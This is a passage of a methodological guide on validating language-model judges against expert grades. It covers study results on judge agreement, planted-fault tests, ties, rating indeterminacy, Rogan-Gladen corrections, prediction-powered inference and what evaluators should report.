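The sample should cover the topics, lengths and levels of quality that the judge will score, and include answers from every system it will compare. A random sample gives the fairest estimate of overall error, but it may contain few answers of the kind that matters most. If 10% of students fail, 200 random essays will include only about 20 failing ones, too few to show how often the judge passes an essay it should fail. The evaluator can add more weak essays, but then has to weight each group by its share of all essays when estimating the overall error.

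At least two experts should grade each answer independently, before seeing the judge's grade. They also need practice. For *LFQA-E*, a benchmark of long answers, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) let annotators start only after they reached 90% consistency on 35 practice items.

Before anyone tunes the prompt, the evaluator should set some of the graded answers aside and use them only to test the finished judge. Otherwise the best of many prompts will look better than it is, as probably happened with the 27 prompts that Corsi and colleagues compared. If the judge will face new questions, the evaluator should set aside all the answers to some questions, not just some answers to each question.

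The table matches a statistic to each use of the scores.

| Use of the scores | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Ranking systems | The order of the systems' average scores from the judge and from experts |
| Passing or failing individuals | False passes and false fails at the pass mark |
| Giving individual marks | Absolute-agreement ICC and the average error |
| Tracking change over time | The gap between judge and experts at each date |

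A judge that always scores answers 10 points too low can still measure changes in answer quality over time. The comparison will be misleading if the judge becomes harsher or if newer answers have a style that it overrates, so experts need to grade some answers from each period.

The evaluator should also decide in advance how much error is acceptable, and apply that limit to the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the single estimate. Suppose a school will accept a judge that passes at most 5% of failing essays. A judge that passes none of 20 failing essays in a test could still have a true error rate of nearly 14% on such essays. The judge would need to grade about 60 failing essays without a mistake to bring the upper end of the interval below 5%.

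### Why overall preferences are a weak test of report graders

Many benchmarks for research reports test their judge by asking experts which of two reports they prefer overall. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, examined what this test can show. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions that averages four measures of a report:

- **Answer recall:** the share of required points that the report covers.
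- **Answer relevance:** the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- **Citation precision:** the share of citations that support their claims.
- **Citation recall:** the share of claims that the citations fully support.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge. Five experts ranked reports from six systems in sets of three, with two experts ranking each set. Each expert took 45 to 50 minutes per set, so the 200 sets took more than 300 hours in total and cost roughly $10,000 at the average pay of $31 an hour.

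The judge agreed moderately well with the experts when ranking whole systems. Its ranking of the six systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.40 with theirs, meaning the two rankings put about 70% of the pairs of systems in the same order. The correlation rose to 0.60 on comparisons where the experts agreed with each other, and to 1.00 when the researchers also excluded one system, Elicit. They excluded it after finding that its reports were a consistent source of disagreement, so the perfect score probably overstates how well the judge matches the experts. The disagreement may have arisen because the study had changed the formatting of Elicit's reports. For individual reports, the correlation was only 0.25.

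The judge's overall score agreed with the experts' preference on 51.6% of pairs, close to the 55.0% on which two experts agreed. The judge therefore looks almost as good as another expert, but the experts disagreed too often for their preferences to settle much about a single report. Part of their disagreement comes from ties, because the 55.0% figure counts it as a full disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that half credit for these cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. But even half credit for every pair on which the experts disagreed would raise it to only 77.5%, so they must have used a more generous rule.

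In a smaller experiment, the experts also rated each of the four qualities separately. "Near-experts" graded answers to questions in or near their field, while "deep experts" graded answers to questions they had written themselves about topics they knew very well. The table shows how often the judge's score for each quality agreed with the expert's overall preference and with the expert's rating of that quality.

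| Judge's score for | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: same quality | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The judge did much better at recognizing missing content when the experts answered the same question as it did. An evaluator who had only the preferences might have concluded that it couldn't recognize missing content. The citation results also improved, to 75% for precision and 69% for recall, once the judge and the experts checked the same claims. These percentages come from only 60 and 75 pairs of reports, so differences of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

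The experts also valued different things. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. A judge can't match both, so the evaluator has to decide whose priorities the score should represent.

The judge's overall score agreed with near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs and with deep experts' on 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge grades more like a general researcher than a specialist. That is plausible, but the two groups graded different questions, and one of the systems changed between the experiments. When the experts reviewed their disagreements with the judge about relevance, near-experts more often switched to its answer after reading its reasons, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. Since reading the judge's reasons can change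 experts' answers, there is good reason to collect their grades before showing anyone the judge's.

Hwang and colleagues recommend using specialists when a quality takes deep knowledge to assess, and near-experts when the judge should represent ordinary readers. They also found that agreement rose when they compared only three systems of clearly different quality, so high agreement may mean only that the test was easy.

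### Planting faults in good reports

An evaluator can avoid some of this subjectivity by damaging an answer on purpose. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did this with the work of AI research agents. They had a language model add one fault to an agent's report or to the record of its reasoning and searches. Two people checked that the fault was present in the altered version, absent from the original, and the only major change. This produced 472 pairs. A judge graded each version separately and succeeded if it scored the original higher.

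None of the 14 judges reached 55% in any of the three areas. GPT-OSS-120B scored highest on faults in reasoning, at 45.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on faults in using tools, at 54.5%, and on faults in reports, at 47.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.0% on faults in reports.

Equal scores count as failures here, as they usually did in LongJudgeBench, so these figures don't mean that the judges did worse than guessing. The faults were also deliberately small, and a sensible grader might not take a whole point off a long report for one. But an unchanged score is a serious failure if the fault is a false claim that ruins the conclusion.

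With a rubric, judging one section at a time raised GPT-5.4's success on report faults from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. Judging by section worked better for local faults such as missing evidence, but reading the whole text worked better for problems such as drifting off topic. An evaluator who needs to catch both kinds could run the two checks separately.

The benchmark measures missed faults but not false alarms. A judge that reads 30 sections of a real report has 30 chances to raise a false alarm. Evaluators who plant faults in their own answers should therefore include some unaltered copies. If the judge often scores one of two identical copies lower, some of its apparent detections of planted faults are due to variation between runs.

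### Close comparisons and ties

LFQA-E tests whether judges can choose between two similar answers when given a reference answer. It contains 7,323 comparisons on 1,618 questions. The English questions come from an internet forum and the Chinese ones from exam papers. Experts checked that each reference covered the key points. The annotators then chose the more accurate and complete answer or declared a tie. The table gives the percentage of their verdicts that other graders matched.

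| Grader | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Three new human graders | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| o1-mini | 62.9 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 53.2 |
| Auto-J, a model trained for judging | 66.8 | 51.9 |
| Comparing length alone | 42.8 | 52.6 |

On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o did barely better than a rule based only on length. Having a reference answer did not make these judges reliable on close comparisons. These models are old as of late 2026, so the gap between model judges and people may now be smaller.

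The judges also rarely recognized when two answers were equally good. GPT-4o identified only 9.2% of the English ties and 14.6% of the Chinese ones, and the other general-purpose models did no better. If a test contains few ties, a judge can miss most of them and still have good overall accuracy. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy on ties separately. They should also decide beforehand how to count ties, since this choice had a large effect on the results of Hwang and colleagues and of Wang, He and colleagues.

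### When more than one score is reasonable

Two experts may score the same answer differently without either being wrong. For example, an answer that explains transcription well but translation in little detail might reasonably earn a 7 or an 8. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing each expert to choose one score can lead an evaluator to select the wrong judge.

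Guerdan and colleagues prove that single choices can't reveal which grades people considered reasonable unless the instructions say what to do when several fit. Suppose 100 teachers grade an essay near the pass mark. Fifty think only a pass is reasonable, 20 think only a fail is, and 30 would accept either. If those 30 split evenly, the essay gets 65 passes and 35 fails. If they all fail it, it gets 50 of each. The recorded grades differ even though the teachers' opinions are the same. A language model could therefore accept the same grades as the teachers and still look inaccurate because it chooses differently when both fit.

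One study compared eight models as judges on 11 rating tasks. For toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's single choices, and Mistral Small came seventh. When the researchers allowed for more than one reasonable rating per comment, Mistral Small came first, and Claude did 30% worse at matching people's decisions. But the datasets contained only single choices, so the researchers had to simulate which other ratings people might have accepted. The result shows that choosing a judge by its agreement with single choices can go badly wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

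The simplest remedy is to tell experts how to resolve doubt, for example by giving the lower score or choosing "borderline". If the instructions can't settle it, experts can mark every score they consider reasonable. The judge does the same over several runs, and the evaluator compares the two sets of shares:

error for one answer = sum over all scores of (share of judge's runs accepting the score − share of experts accepting it)²

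Evaluators who already have single grades don't need to start again. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items and using them to adjust the remaining grades worked almost as well as collecting both for every item. The method covers scales with separate levels, not continuous scores such as 1 to 100. For those, experts could perhaps give a range such as 62 to 68, but Guerdan and colleagues didn't test this.

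### How far to trust a single grade

Knowing that a judge is right 80% of the time doesn't show which of its grades are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to estimate the risk of a wrong grade on each item without using human grades. On two benchmarks, five models chose between pairs of answers under six conditions, which combined both orders of the answers with three wordings of the rubric. One wording was standard, one was strict and rejected any answer with a material error, and one told the judge to check the facts first.

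They fitted a statistical model to the probabilities behind the verdicts:

log-odds that A wins = a × q + b + d + k + random error

Here q is the panel's shared preference on that item, a is how strongly a particular judge follows it, and b is that judge's general lean toward A. d is the effect of the order or wording on every judge, and k is any extra effect on the particular judge. The model predicts each judge's verdict on an item from the other judges' responses.

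This gives three warning signs. The panel may have no clear preference, a judge may be unsure or conflict with the prediction, or the verdict may depend heavily on order and wording. Ba and colleagues convert each sign to a percentile between 0 and 1, called u, c and s here, and combine them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

One item had percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which give a risk of 0.79. In a Chatbot Arena case, where the researchers could vary only the order of the answers, every judge chose A although people preferred B. The verdict was unusually sensitive to order, so its risk was 0.97 even though the judges agreed.

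| Benchmark | Panel wrong on all items | Panel wrong on the lowest-risk half |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% |

The method separated safer verdicts from riskier ones better than measuring disagreement alone did. But even in the safer half, between about one in six and one in four verdicts were wrong. The results for LLMBar and LLMEval² are imprecise because the tests used only 83 and 40 items, respectively.

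This is indirect evidence about long answers, because the judges could only reply A or B and the paper's examples include choosing an eight-character password and rhymes for "moon". When a judge scores one report alone, there is no second answer to swap with it, so an evaluator could instead reword the rubric or reorder its criteria or anchors, then see whether the score crosses a grade boundary. If it does, a person should check the report. A stable score can still be wrong, so people should also check a random sample of reports with stable scores.

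### Correcting a reported pass rate

When only the overall pass rate matters, an evaluator can correct it without knowing which verdicts were wrong. This takes two figures from a sample that experts have graded. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate combines good answers that it rightly passes with bad answers that it wrongly passes:

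judge's pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a correction for sensitivity and specificity to model judges' pass rates. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and fails 70% of bad ones (a specificity of 0.7). If it passes 70% of 1,000 answers, the corrected rate is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or about 67%. With 667 good answers and 333 bad ones, the judge would pass about 600 of the good and 100 of the bad, which matches the 700 it passed.

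The correction is small here only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. With the same judge, the correction changes other pass rates much more.

| Judge's pass rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 100% |

The correction doesn't fix individual grades. In the example, the judge wrongly passed 100 answers and wrongly failed 67, so 167 verdicts were wrong although the total number of passes was off by only 33.

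Its confidence interval has to include uncertainty about the judge's errors as well as about the pass rate. For n answers graded by the judge, and separate expert-graded samples of G good answers and B bad ones, the variance is approximately

variance = [P(1 − P)/n + (1 − T)² × S(1 − S)/B + T² × R(1 − R)/G] / (R + S − 1)²

P is the judge's pass rate, T the corrected rate, R the sensitivity and S the specificity. The 95% interval is T plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. If experts graded 200 other answers and found 133 good and 67 bad, the interval runs from about 57% to 76%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues make small adjustments that improve the interval's accuracy when samples are small. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 67% to 73%, far narrower than the evidence supports.

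Even running the judge on an unlimited number of answers would reduce the margin only from about 10 points to 8, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 expert grades. The same principle works for scales with several levels, but experts then have to grade enough answers at each level to show how often the judge mistakes that level for another.

### Combining a few expert grades with many from the judge

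If experts have already graded 200 randomly chosen answers, the evaluator could use their pass rate and ignore the judge. In this example, the margin would be 6.5 points, narrower than the corrected judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that, for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, human votes alone would have given a more precise estimate than any corrected judge. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the correction can give a more precise estimate than the expert grades alone, even when half of the answers are good.

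Prediction-powered inference makes better use of both sets of grades. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it combines a small labeled sample with predictions for a much larger one. For a pass rate or an average score, the estimate is

estimate = experts' average on the sample + w × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the sample)

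The weight w is larger when the judge follows the experts more closely. Suppose experts pass 66.5% of the sample, and the judge passes 66% of the sample but 70% of the other answers. The sample was probably a little weaker than the rest, so with a w of 0.63 the estimate rises to 69%. If the judge's grades were random, w would be close to 0 and the estimate would stay close to the experts' 66.5%.

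Here are the margins of error for the example, with 200 expert grades and 1,000 other answers graded by the judge:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | ±6.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±9.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.4 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses expert grades only to measure the judge's errors, so it ignores the information they contain about the pass rate. However, the expert-graded answers can be easier or harder than the answers being evaluated, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Prediction-powered inference requires experts to grade a random sample of the answers being evaluated, but Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found it more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for pass-or-fail verdicts.

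How much a model's verdicts add to human votes depends on the model. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human preferences between chatbots. If its errors were evenly spread and half of the votes went each way, adding unlimited verdicts from it would make 1,000 human votes only as informative as about 1,155. The paper proposes keeping only the comparisons on which a trained filter predicts that the model will agree with people.

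Comparing two systems is riskier than estimating one pass rate, because the judge may be more accurate on one system's answers than on the other's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
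|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered, separate samples | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, assuming the same error rates for both models turned a small lead for Gemma into a large deficit, with a confidence interval entirely below zero, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Here it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the false certainty, but the interval then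 ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference identified the right winner but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true difference. No correction makes up for a judge this poor, and Fiedler recommends drawing a weaker conclusion instead of choosing the method that gives the most favorable result.

### What to report

Fiedler's checklist asks evaluators to say whether the scores are corrected, how they estimated the judge's errors, and what kinds of uncertainty the intervals cover. Another team also needs enough detail to repeat the grading:

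- **Judge:** the exact model version, the provider and dates of use, the temperature and other settings, the number of runs, and how the evaluator combined them.
- **Prompt:** the complete text, including the scale, rubric, references and anchors in their original order.
- **Rules:** how the evaluator treated ties, refusals, unreadable scores and answers too long for the judge.
- **Answers:** how the evaluator chose them, which systems or students wrote them, and which ones served to tune the prompt.
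- **Experts:** their number and expertise, their instructions, and how well they agreed before discussing their grades.
- **Results:** the statistic and the limit set in advance, the raw and corrected scores with intervals, and the judge's error rates for each system.

Publishing the individual grades from the judge and the experts lets readers calculate other statistics that suit their own purposes. If the provider withdraws or updates the model, those grades and the fixed set of essays used to monitor new versions may be the only way to compare old scores with new ones.

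For the pass-rate example, a short report could read: "The judge passed 700 of 1,000 answers. We tested it on 200 other answers, chosen at random from the same source and graded by experts. Its sensitivity was 0.90 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.95) and its specificity was 0.70 (0.59 to 0.81). The corrected pass rate is 67% (57% to 76%). We did not use the judge to pass or fail individual students."
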